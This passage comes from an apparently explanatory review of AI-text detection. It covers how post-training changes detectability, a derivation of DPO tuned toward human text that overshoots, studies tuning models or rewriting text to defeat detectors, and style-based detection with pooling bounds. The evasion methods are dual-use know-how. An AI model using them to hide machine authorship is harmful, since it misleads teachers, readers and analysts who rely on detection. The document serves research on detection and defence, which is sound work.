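All these studies compare a base model with a finished assistant, which has been through several kinds of training. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the shift could come from the example answers, the preference tuning, the safety rules or the chat format.

Supervised fine-tuning alone can leave a strong trace. Lee and colleagues ran their finished detector on a version of OLMo-7B trained on example answers without preference tuning, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the kind of text. Preference tuning may change the trace in less obvious ways. In Tulu-3, Anand and colleagues' intervention lowered Pangram's detection rate by 12 to 59 points after supervised fine-tuning, depending on the domain, but by no more than 12 points after the subsequent DPO stage. These drops measure how easily one intervention removes the trace, which may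 have little to do with how strong the trace is.

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, compared three versions of Llama-7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after RLHF. They ran GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT on each version's output for two tasks, following instructions and answering questions from the StackExchange forums. The table gives the AUROCs.

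| Task and detector | Base | After fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The RLHF step raised both detectors' scores by 0.11 on instructions, but on questions it lowered Fast-DetectGPT's score by 0.05 and GPTZero's by 0.10. The claim in the paper's abstract that RLHF tends to make text more detectable is therefore true only for instructions.

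Xu and Zubiaga point out that the forum answers mix prose with snippets of code, and that GPTZero's training data may have included little text of this kind. That could explain why GPTZero did worse than Fast-DetectGPT on this task, but it is a poor explanation for the fall after tuning, because all three versions of the model answered the same kind of question.

Another possible explanation is the difference in training data. The instruction-following model learned from answers written by an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and its preference labels came from language models standing in for human raters. The question-answering model learned from answers by StackExchange users, with those users' votes as the preferences. If the training data explain why the results differ, the effect of preference tuning depends on whose writing it rewards, and it should be clearest when the human text is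 always the preferred answer.

The experiment is too small and untidy to establish this. Each AUROC rests on 100 human and 100 machine texts. If the samples are independent, the fall from 0.91 to 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.036, and chance would produce a change that large about one time in 20. The rise from 0.68 to 0.91 is more than five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

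Length might explain part of that rise, since both detectors did better on longer texts. When asked what soil suits a cactus, for example, the base model answered in one six-word sentence, while the RLHF version wrote a paragraph that also covered watering and sunlight. Xu and Zubiaga took the human texts from a collection of biomedical answers, while the models were explaining things like cacti and badminton. This mismatch can't easily explain the rise by itself, because the same kind of human text was used for all three versions, but it makes the AUROCs hard to interpret as general detection rates. The two tasks differed in who wrote the training answers, but also in subject, the presence of code and who trained the models.

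Xu and Zubiaga attribute the rise on instructions partly to a loss of variety. The share of distinct word sequences in the output fell from 0.42 in the base model to 0.24 after fine-tuning and 0.18 after RLHF. Longer outputs repeat more sequences anyway, so some of this drop may be another effect of length, and a measure of similarity in meaning barely changed. Still, *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) supports the general finding, reporting that people use a larger stock of both words and phrases than language models do. The tuning formula also predicts this kind of narrowing.

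### Human-like text, or unfamiliar text?

When a detector classifies 91% of base-model text as human, the text may resemble human writing, or the detector may not have been trained to recognize base-model text.

Developers of commercial detectors have good reason to focus on assistants, which produce most machine text. In *Pangram 3.3*, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) describe better recall on the newest Claude and GPT models and list a test on text from Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena), but no separate test on base models. Trained detectors can be very accurate on text like their training data but wrong with high confidence on other text. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that strong detectors could make this error on human text from an unfamiliar domain, labeling it machine-written.

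Lee and colleagues also found the reverse of the base-model case. One of the older detectors they tested, trained on the output of GPT-2, a base model from 2019, had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68 on GPT-4's text, not much better than guessing. This doesn't show that GPT-4 writes more like a person than GPT-2 did. Another detector, trained on ChatGPT's answers, scored 0.998 on the kind of text it had learned from but 0.24 on stories by Claude 3 Opus, which means it usually ranked a human story as more machine-like than one of Claude's.

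There is also direct evidence that a classifier can recognise base-model text if it has seen some before. *Do LLMs write like humans?* trained a classifier on its 66 features to sort texts into seven classes, one for people and one for each model. The classifier mistook only 4.2% of the machine texts for human ones. A third of the machine texts came from base models, so even if all those mistakes were base-model texts, it still recognised about 87% of base-model texts as machine-written. The task may have been a little easy, since the base models sometimes got stuck repeating themselves, whereas Anand and colleagues had removed such text.

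Results are mixed for zero-shot detectors, which shouldn't have this blind spot. In Anand and colleagues' comparison, Fast-DetectGPT was the exception in not flagging post-trained text more often than base-model text. In Xu and Zubiaga's, it separated the untuned Llama's forum answers from human ones with an AUROC of 0.91. But Binoculars, another zero-shot detector, did flag post-trained text more often, as the trained detectors did.

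Both explanations are probably right. Counts of grammatical features, which don't depend on any detector, show that post-training moves text away from human habits. Post-training also moves text towards the kind that commercial detectors are best tuned to recognise, and the 89-point gap on Pangram combines the two effects. Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that current detectors respond more to artefacts of instruction tuning than to features common to all machine text. This hardly matters to a teacher whose pupils use ordinary chatbots, because detectors are tuned to that kind of text. But a 9% detection rate doesn't prove that base models write like people, because the rate also reflects which text the detectors are tuned to.

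### The person behind the text

The same pull towards a common style may make it harder to identify a person who writes with an assistant's help. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning. The findings indicate that clues to a writer's identity and personality could become harder to find. It is unknown how much of this comes from preference tuning. Measuring that would require a comparison with base models doing the same editing.

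*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that models asked to make minimal edits to essays still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. People revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Pronouns are among the function words that stylometry relies on most, so a pupil who asks a chatbot only to tidy an essay may lose some of the evidence that they wrote it.

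## What happens when training rewards resemblance to human writing?

Xu and Zubiaga's forum experiment hinted that preference tuning might make text harder to detect when it rewards human writing. The clearest test is to train on pairs in which the preferred answer is always human-written. After such training, some detectors missed nearly all of a model's text, while others still caught almost all of it. In the one experiment that compared individual features of the text with those of human writing, the tuned text differed from human writing about as much as the untuned text did.

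### What developers say they want

Developers of public chatbots say they want more natural prose, but their announcements don't describe training models to match human text. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it said it wanted to make ChatGPT "more enjoyable to talk to", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) promises a "more focused yet natural conversational style", with fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath.", and cites user feedback as the reason. Later entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" and fewer answers full of bullet points. Anthropic promised less stock phrasing in Claude Fable 5.1, and testers at the technology publication Every saw fewer signs of AI in its prose. According to MacRumors (2026), Anthropic says Fable 5.2, released in November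 2026, communicates even more clearly.

These aims best fit the first meaning of "sounding human", writing text that people prefer. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) likewise promises focused answers and tighter formatting, which are traits of a good assistant more than of human writing. Some of the changes don't involve training. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 more conversational by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Users can also now tell ChatGPT to avoid em dashes, but Windows Report's *OpenAI finally fixes ChatGPT's 'em dash' problem* notes that the update doesn't remove them by default.

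Removing a known tell is also a much smaller change than matching human writing. The sample answers OpenAI published with GPT-5.3 Instant show the difference. Asked why someone can't find love in San Francisco, the older model began by assuring the user "you're not broken". The new model dropped that line, but its answer had nine numbered headings, up from six. All the new model's sample answers except a poem included a sentence near the end that began "If you want". Thirteen days later, an update reduced the use of that phrase too. People also write "if you want", so a model that never used it would still differ from them.

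A developer can remove tells without wanting to hide where text comes from. The release of Fable 5.1 and its sister model removed some accidental signs of origin, but TechSpot reports that these were also the first new Claude models with invisible watermarks. Anthropic had announced the watermarks in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

### The ideal result of always preferring human text

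We can work out what DPO would do if it rewarded human text directly, with a person writing every preferred answer and the starting model writing every rejected one. Let *p*_human(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a person answers prompt *x* with *y*, and *p*_model(*y*|*x*) the probability that the starting model does.

Take any two answers to the same prompt, *a* and *b*. In some training pairs *a* is the human answer and *b* is the model's, which happens with a frequency proportional to *p*_human(*a*) × *p*_model(*b*). The reverse happens with a frequency proportional to *p*_human(*b*) × *p*_model(*a*). DPO's loss is smallest when the gap between the two answers' scores matches these odds:

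$$s(a)-s(b)=\log\frac{p_{\text{human}}(a\mid x)\,p_{\text{model}}(b\mid x)}{p_{\text{human}}(b\mid x)\,p_{\text{model}}(a\mid x)}$$

One score satisfies this for every pair at once, namely log(*p*_human/*p*_model), plus any constant that depends only on the prompt. This is the reward that the training implies, even though nobody wrote it down. In DPO the score also equals β log(π_θ/*p*_model). Setting the two equal and solving for the tuned model gives

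$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{human}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

When β is 1, *p*_model cancels and the tuned model writes exactly as people do. When β is larger, the model moves only part of the way toward human writing. When β is smaller, it overshoots. If a pattern is more common in human writing than in the starting model's, it is even more common in the tuned model's.

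Suppose a feature appears in 40% of human texts and 20% of the model's, and the two sources don't otherwise differ. The odds of the feature are 2/3 for people and 1/4 for the model, a ratio of 8/3. Tuning multiplies the model's odds by (8/3)^(1/β). With β at 0.5, the model's new odds are 1/4 × 64/9 = 16/9, so the feature appears in 64% of its texts. The last column of the table shows the opposite case, a feature that the model overuses.

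| β | Tuned rate, if people use the feature in 40% of texts and the model in 20% | Tuned rate, if people use it in 20% and the model in 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.004% |

Overshooting can completely defeat existing detectors without making a model's text any harder to recognise. For example, a detector might rely only on the feature in the first case, having learned that texts without it are more likely to be machine-written. Its AUROC would be 0.60 on the original model but 0.38 on the model tuned with β at 0.5, where it would tend to rank human texts as more machine-like than the model's. A detector that learned the new pattern would have an AUROC of 0.62, slightly better than the old detector had on the original model.

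Real training doesn't reach the ideal that the formula describes, because runs use a few thousand pairs and stop early. Page-length human and machine texts also differ in so many ways that a good classifier can nearly always tell them apart, so the ideal gap between their scores is very large. The loss keeps pushing the scores apart for as long as training continues, so the result depends on both β and when the run stops.

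The implied reward is also the best possible score for distinguishing the original model's text from people's. Dai, Jiang and Deng (2025) use this connection in *HLPD*. They trained a model to prefer human texts to machine-revised versions, then used it to detect machine text. On text from advanced models, its average AUROC exceeded Fast-DetectGPT's by 34%. They replaced DPO's loss with a simpler one that has no finite optimum, so the formula doesn't describe their model exactly, but the pairs and the direction of training are the same.

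### Repeating the process

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) repeat this kind of training in a procedure called SPIN. In each round, the current model answers the prompts in a dataset. Training then teaches it to prefer the dataset's answers to its own, with the current model as the reference. The tuned model generates the rejected answers for the next round. Chen and colleagues prove the same formula for one round, with λ in place of β.

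They also prove that, for a suitable λ, no further gain is possible only when the model's distribution equals the dataset's. This doesn't guarantee that the model will reach that distribution. According to the formula, each round multiplies the gap between the model's log odds and the target's by 1 − 1/λ. With λ at 2, the gap halves each round, and the rate in the first example goes from 20% to 29%, 34% and 37% on its way to 40%. With λ at 0.5, the gap changes sign each round but stays the same size, so the rate alternates between 20% and 64%. With a smaller λ, the swings grow.

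Chen and colleagues say that raising λ as the model approaches the target makes training more stable. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) names unstable optimisation as one of SPIN's two main limitations, although it analyses a different problem. When the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, the two scores cancel, and the pair no longer indicates how the model should change.

SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, with smaller gains in later rounds. These benchmarks measure skills such as mathematics and common sense, not whether the text became harder to detect. The preferred answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that its creators produced with OpenAI's models, so they weren't really human either.

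In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks how most commuters travel in Southampton. The preferred answer begins "I don't have access to current data". Before SPIN, the model invents precise percentages. After one round, its answer begins "I do not have access to the latest updates", which is more honest but also a typical chatbot phrase. The training makes the model's output more like the preferred answers, whether or not a person wrote them.

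### Training on real news articles

In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) tuned two small assistants, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, on human-written BBC news articles and scientific abstracts. Each model wrote its own version of a text from only the headline or title, and DPO then trained it to prefer the original. The first round used about 7,400 pairs of news articles for Llama and 7,200 for Gemma, or about 6,100 pairs of abstracts for either model.

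The researchers tested six detectors. Mage, RADAR and LLM-DetectAIve are existing trained detectors, and Binoculars is the zero-shot detector from Anand and colleagues' comparison. They trained the other two on the study's own data. One was a version of RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify text, and the other was a support vector machine that used measurements of grammar and vocabulary.

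The table gives F1 scores before and after one round of DPO. Each score is the average of the F1 for machine text and the F1 for human text. Half the test texts were human, so guessing at random would score about 0.5 and labelling everything human would score 0.33.

| Detector | Llama, news | Llama, abstracts | Gemma, news | Gemma, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mage | 0.76 → 0.40 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.71 → 0.65 | 0.76 → 0.70 |
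| RADAR | 0.94 → 0.79 | 0.38 → 0.37 | 0.70 → 0.60 | 0.38 → 0.37 |
| LLM-DetectAIve | 0.72 → 0.53 | 0.50 → 0.46 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.54 → 0.53 |
| Binoculars | 0.99 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.61 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.58 → 0.45 |
| Support vector machine | 0.94 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.70 | 0.99 → 0.93 |
| RoBERTa | 1.00 → 0.52 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 0.99 |

On Llama's news articles, the tuning took Binoculars from near-perfect detection to labelling almost everything human. RoBERTa's score of 0.52 there means that it caught only about a fifth of the machine-written articles, assuming it still recognised nearly all the human ones. In the other three columns, the tuning barely changed RoBERTa's scores. Some of the low scores in those columns also have little to do with the training, since RADAR was already failing on abstracts before it, and Binoculars on Gemma's news.

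A second round of training, with fewer pairs, changed little for Llama's news articles but lowered RoBERTa's score on Gemma's abstracts to 0.92. On Gemma's news articles, the support vector machine's score went back up from 0.70 to 0.96. Repeated overshooting could cause such a swing, but no other detector's score on those articles recovered, so the swing is only weak evidence of overshooting.

F1 depends on each detector's threshold for classifying a text as machine-written, so true positive rates at fixed false positive rates are more informative. At a false positive rate of 1%, RADAR caught 93% of Llama's texts before tuning and 62% after. Mage caught 5% before and 1% after, so it was nearly useless at that setting even before tuning. At a false positive rate of 5%, RADAR fell from 99.5% to 76%, and Mage fell from 99.7% to 6%. RADAR's developers had trained it against a paraphraser designed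 to fool it, which Pedrotti and colleagues suggest made it more resistant.

They also tried choosing the pairs deliberately. For each of the ten features that the support vector machine relied on most, they picked pairs in which the human and machine texts differed most. This hurt RADAR more than random pairs did, cutting its true positive rate on Llama's text to 32% at a false positive rate of 1%. It hurt RoBERTa less, leaving an F1 of 0.75 on Llama's news.

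Human raters judged only this version. They saw 100 pairs of news articles for each model, before and after tuning, and picked the article in each pair that they thought was machine-written. Five raters voted on each pair, and the majority was right for 52% of pairs with the original Llama and 70% with the tuned one. For Gemma, the majority's accuracy fell from 79% to 65%. Pedrotti and colleagues conclude that raters were mostly guessing, because most individuals scored between 40% and 60% and agreement was very low. But the majority's accuracy changed by more than chance would usually produce over 100 pairs. Different people judged each version, so some of the change may reflect differences between the raters. Still, these results show no sign that the training made Llama's text more convincing to people, even though it fooled most of the detectors.

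### Different, but no closer

The study's most revealing measurement compares human and machine news articles directly, without a detector. Pedrotti and colleagues used a statistic called Pillai's trace to compare the articles on all the grammatical and vocabulary features at once. With two groups, the statistic can be understood by combining the features into one weighted score, with the weights chosen to separate the groups as well as possible. Pillai's trace is the share of the variation in that score that comes from the difference between the groups. A value of 0 means that the groups have the same average on every feature, and 1 means complete separation.

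The value was 0.763 before tuning, 0.764 after a round of DPO with random pairs, and 0.714 after a round with deliberately chosen pairs. Training on thousands of human articles therefore left the machine articles about as separable from human ones as before. Yet the support vector machine, which used features of the same kind, did much worse on the tuned text. The most likely explanation is that its weights suited the old differences between machine and human text, and the tuned model's text differed from human text in new ways.

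Comparisons of single features support this. Pedrotti and colleagues compared the distributions of 18 features in Llama's articles with those in human writing. After DPO with random pairs, five features were closer to human writing and 13 were further away. The share of proper nouns moved much closer to that in human writing. But lexical density (the proportion of content words such as nouns and verbs) went from having the distribution closest to the human one to having one of the furthest away. Gemma changed less, with 11 features slightly closer and seven further away.

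This is consistent with the model overshooting but doesn't prove it. The distances don't show direction, so a feature may have moved past the human rate or got worse as a side effect of training. The researchers tried β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the formula predicts overshooting at 0.1 and 0.5.

One of the printed samples suggests that some of the new differences are just errors. Its headline is about Iain Henderson, an injured rugby player. The original Llama wrote fluent text about him, while the version tuned on random pairs wrote "31 year old lock propenedly needed a complicated surgery". The version tuned on chosen pairs said he was hurt "during a vs Leinster". A few samples can't show how common such errors are, but the errors could explain why raters found the tuned Llama easier to spot. They also cast some doubt on the paper's claim that the tuned models produce grammatical, coherent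 text.

When Pedrotti and colleagues removed the ten features that the support vector machine had relied on most, its accuracy fell by only one percentage point, because the remaining features carried nearly the same information. A developer who fixed the ten most obvious signs of machine writing might therefore satisfy readers but barely reduce the accuracy of such a classifier.

### Training on one author's books

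Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used a simpler method and aimed at a much narrower target. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to write the author's passage from the description.

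This is supervised fine-tuning, so there are no rejected answers and no β. Chen and colleagues note that the loss is smallest when the model's distribution equals that of its examples. In principle, the model therefore learns the author's own habits without exaggerating them.

For comparison, 28 writers at leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of each author. In the condition without fine-tuning, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages as the writers. Readers then saw one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was better written or closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers.

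Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which can make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. For example, the odds ratio of 8.16 for trained writers judging style corresponds to choosing the AI passage 74% of the time. The table gives all the results as percentages, and those for prompting were calculated from the odds ratios.

| Readers and question | AI passage chosen, prompting only | AI passage chosen, after fine-tuning |
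|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Detection rates fell just as sharply. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. GPTZero's rate went from 91% to zero. At the thresholds used, neither detector flagged any of the human passages.

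The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the two sets of passages differ in more than fine-tuning. The prompted passages came from three models imitating 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone, imitating 30. Each fine-tuned model contributed one passage, so Pangram's 3% is one text out of 30. With so few texts, the true detection rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, though that is still far below 97%.

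The models don't seem to have achieved this by copying. The training data excluded the passages that the writers had to imitate, and the AI versions shared little wording with the originals. Before fine-tuning, clichés explained about 16% of the link between a high Pangram score and trained writers' dislike of a passage. Afterwards, they explained about 1%, which was indistinguishable from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a sign that the training removed machine-like habits rather than merely hiding them.

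Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect in the previous section, where a model trained only on example assistant answers was very easy to detect. So the kind of text a model learns from seems to matter more than whether it learns by imitating examples or from preferences. Training on books may also have moved GPT-4o back towards its base model, whose text current detectors would probably miss. Testing this would require running the same detectors on the base model, which isn't public.

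### How well does this work as disguise?

The author-trained models did best on safety, one of the four tests for obfuscators, since two good commercial detectors missed nearly everything they wrote. Pedrotti and colleagues' training hid Llama's news articles from most detectors, but it didn't hide the other texts from a detector trained on the same kind of material. Both studies tested only whether detectors could tell that a machine had written the text. An authorship verifier might make a more harmful error on the author-trained passages by attributing them to Han Kang, for example, because readers found them closer to the named author than skilled human imitations were.

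The two studies differ most clearly in how natural the generated text was. Readers preferred passages from the author-trained models to those by trained writers, whereas the tuned Llama made odd mistakes and its text became easier for people to identify.

In both cases, it is hard to judge whether meaning was preserved. Llama had only a headline, so it had to make up the details even before tuning. The real Henderson tore a hamstring against Edinburgh. In the untuned model's version, he injured his knee in training. In the tuned versions, he was injured in a match against Leinster, hurting his knee in one and his shoulder in the other. Readers of the fiction were asked to judge style and quality, not whether a passage followed its description.

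After tuning, Llama's news articles remained as statistically distinct from human articles as before, so an analyst who can study the tuned model's output can still detect them. It is unclear whether such an analyst could also detect text from the author-trained models, since Pangram and GPTZero may simply have been unfamiliar with it.

The aim of the training doesn't predict these outcomes. Pedrotti and colleagues wanted to make text that detectors would miss, so that others could build better detectors. Chen and colleagues wanted higher benchmark scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they want prose that users like better. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied whether a model trained on an author's books could compete with that author, which matters in copyright law. They used detectors to help explain readers' choices. They trained their models only for style, but detectors still missed almost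 all of the output.

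## Does a recognisable style remain after common detectors fail?

Llama's tuned news articles fooled most detectors even though they were no closer to human writing. A detector that relied on lasting habits of style might therefore still recognise a tuned model, perhaps without needing thousands of new examples. In the experiments so far, such habits remained after training against a detector but not after rewriting that imitated particular people, at least when the analyst had only one short document. Detection recovered when there were more documents to compare, though sometimes slowly.

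### Learning style from people

A *style representation* is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector), so that texts by the same author get similar vectors whatever their subject. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, trained one on comments by five million Reddit users. They trained it to give similar vectors to pairs of comments that one user had written at different times, and dissimilar vectors to comments by different users. Someone who posts about football in March and tax in June probably punctuates both posts similarly, so the network does best by relying on such habits.

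The usual measure of likeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8), and 0 for vectors at right angles. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well cosine similarity distinguishes writers, using Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 reviewers. They defined the distance between two reviews as 1 minus their cosine similarity. With the best of six representations, the average distance was 0.197 for two reviews by the same person and 0.371 for reviews by different people. The AUROC for telling same-author pairs from different-author pairs was 0.96, even though no reviewer had written twice about the same category of product.

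To detect machine text, an analyst needs a few texts known to come from a machine. The detector computes a vector from them and scores a questioned text by its similarity to that vector. The detector's network doesn't have to be trained on any machine text, because it can treat a language model as another author with its own habits.

In the 2024 study, Rivera Soto and colleagues measured detection only at false positive rates up to 1%. They rescaled the area under that part of the ROC curve (the restricted AUROC) so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Their detector scored 0.87 when the known and questioned texts each came in groups of five short documents, which means it caught about 74% of machine texts, averaged over that range of false positive rates. With groups of ten, it scored 0.96. A network that represented meaning instead of style scored 0.62 with groups of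 five and 0.72 with groups of ten.

Pairing comments from different times doesn't fully separate style from subject, because people keep their interests as well as their habits. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, used no information about authors and instead trained a network to restore a human text from a machine's paraphrase of it. A fixed vector supplied the original's meaning, so a second, trainable vector had to supply whatever else the paraphrase had changed, which is roughly the text's style. With five known machine examples, this representation had a restricted AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the best earlier representation. With one example it scored 0.69, the same as the zero-shot detector Binoculars.

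### Tuning a model against a detector

In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2026), the same three researchers, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, tested whether style survives an attempt to defeat detection. They tuned three small open models with DPO, using a detector's scores to choose which of a model's own answers counted as preferred. They did this once with the zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT and once with StyleDetect, which is built on a style representation. The table gives average AUROCs on Reddit comments, over the full range of false positive rates.

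| Detector | Before tuning | Tuned against Fast-DetectGPT | Tuned against StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Binoculars | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| SemDetect (meaning only) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| StyleDetect | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Tuning against Fast-DetectGPT also defeated Binoculars, which works on similar principles. Both detectors were already weak on these short comments. A score of 0.35 also overstates how well the tuned model evades detection, because an analyst who knew that the ranking was usually backwards could reverse it and get 0.65, as good as before. The tuning seems to have made the model's text less predictable than human writing, which is the overshooting described in the previous section.

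StyleDetect's near-perfect score isn't directly comparable with those of the zero-shot detectors, because Rivera Soto and colleagues gave it 100 examples that the same model had generated before it was tuned. They did this to test whether tuning had moved the text away from the original model's style. If it had, the tuned model's text would no longer have resembled the examples.

SemDetect is a control for this advantage because it received the same 100 examples but compared texts by meaning. Its AUROC never rose above 0.67, so having examples can't by itself explain StyleDetect's success. But SemDetect's scores were about as stable under tuning as StyleDetect's, so the comparison is better evidence about why StyleDetect is accurate than about why it is robust.

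An analyst often won't know which model to collect examples from. In a test on three newer models, StyleDetect had a restricted AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 with examples from the right model and 0.75 to 0.91 with examples from a different one. Performance fell most for Mistral-Nemo, where the average share of machine texts caught dropped from about 62% to 50%. The other two models were both from the Qwen family, which made it easier to detect one using examples from the other.

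It is less clear why StyleDetect held up even when models were trained to evade it. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that "human writing is not a monolith", so training a model to look less like a machine gives it no single human style to imitate. Another possibility is that a model's answers all share its style, so choosing the more human-looking of two teaches it almost nothing about writing differently.

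In the StyleDetect experiment, a machine wrote even the preferred answers, whereas people wrote them in Pedrotti and colleagues' experiment. StyleDetect's success therefore shows that style can survive training against a detector, but not that it would survive training towards human-written text.

Rivera Soto and colleagues also tried five ways of altering finished text, such as paraphrasing it. StyleDetect's AUROC was 0.98 on unaltered text and between 0.87 and 0.99 on altered text. The lowest score came from a program that rewrites text in another person's style, but that program made the text easier for Binoculars to detect, raising its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92. Mahmood and colleagues found a similar effect with older obfuscators, which left detectable traces of their own.

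### Text fitted to one person's style

This suggested that evading both kinds of detector would require matching a particular person's style and the statistical properties of human text. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained a rewriting system to do both. On single documents of up to 128 tokens rewritten by the system, all nine detectors they tried, including three based on style, performed close to chance.

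They then averaged each detector's scores over several documents. The table gives the restricted AUROCs of whichever detector did best on blog posts by three newer models. The figures in brackets are the average share of machine texts caught.

| Blog posts pooled | Unaltered machine text | Text fitted to a person's style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 (82%) | 0.59 (18%) |
| 5 | 1.00 (100%) | 0.87 (74%) |
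| 10 | 1.00 (100%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| 25 | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) |

Blogs were the easiest case for the analyst, probably because the system was trained only on Reddit's more casual writing. With ten documents, the best detector scored 0.68 on Reddit comments and 0.62 on Amazon reviews, catching about 35% and 25% of the machine text. In the main experiment, which used older models, the rewritten Reddit comments remained hard to detect even in groups of 50, but comments from a model tuned against Fast-DetectGPT became easy to detect in groups of five.

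Two features of the design make the analyst's task look easier than it would be with a real account. The researchers picked the best of nine detectors after seeing the results, which nobody investigating a real account could do. Their test sets also contained only one human text per author, so each pooled group of human documents came from several people. A real account usually belongs to one person, which makes a considerable difference.

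### How much two sources must differ

The recovery with more documents follows from a general result about how well any detector can do. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived the limit for a single sample in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, using the *total variation distance* (TV) between human and machine text. A property of a text, such as containing the word "whilst", may be more common in one kind of text than in the other. TV is the largest such difference in frequency across all possible properties. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

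Being flagged by a detector is also a property, so a detector's true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% catches at most 21% of machine texts. AUROC is the area under the curve of true positive rates plotted against false positive rates. With TV at 0.2, the highest possible curve rises in a straight line from 0.2 to 1 as the false positive rate goes from 0 to 0.8, and then stays at 1. The area under it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. The same calculation for any TV gives

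$$\text{AUROC}\;\le\;\frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

This is an upper limit, and detectors may do worse. In the previous section's example, where a feature appeared in 40% of human texts and 20% of the model's, TV was 0.2 but the AUROC was only 0.60.

The bound applies to every detector, including those not yet invented, whether "human text" means everyone's writing or one person's. But it doesn't determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV would shrink as language models improved, making reliable detection increasingly hard. In their tests on real text, larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to the web text they were trained on. However, TV between whole texts is practically impossible to measure, so the researchers first sorted all tokens into just five groups. GPT-2 also lacked the post-training that moves text away from human habits.

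Ordinary machine text can still be distinguished from human text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 benchmarks. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was just asked to judge who wrote a text, each caught 97% of the fully machine-written documents with a false positive rate of 0.01%. (One of the researchers works for Pangram.) The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is at least the difference between those two rates, so it must be about 0.97 or more for these collections. An analyst with a page of ordinary chatbot prose therefore rarely needs a second document. Pooling documents matters mainly for very short texts and for text fitted to a human style.

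### Pooling documents

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small TV for one document needn't stay small for many. If an analyst has *n* independent documents, all from people or all from a machine, the relevant TV is the distance between whole groups of *n*. As *n* grows, this distance approaches 1 exponentially fast, as long as human and machine text differ at all. According to their theorem, reaching a target AUROC of ε takes a number of documents of the order of

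$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

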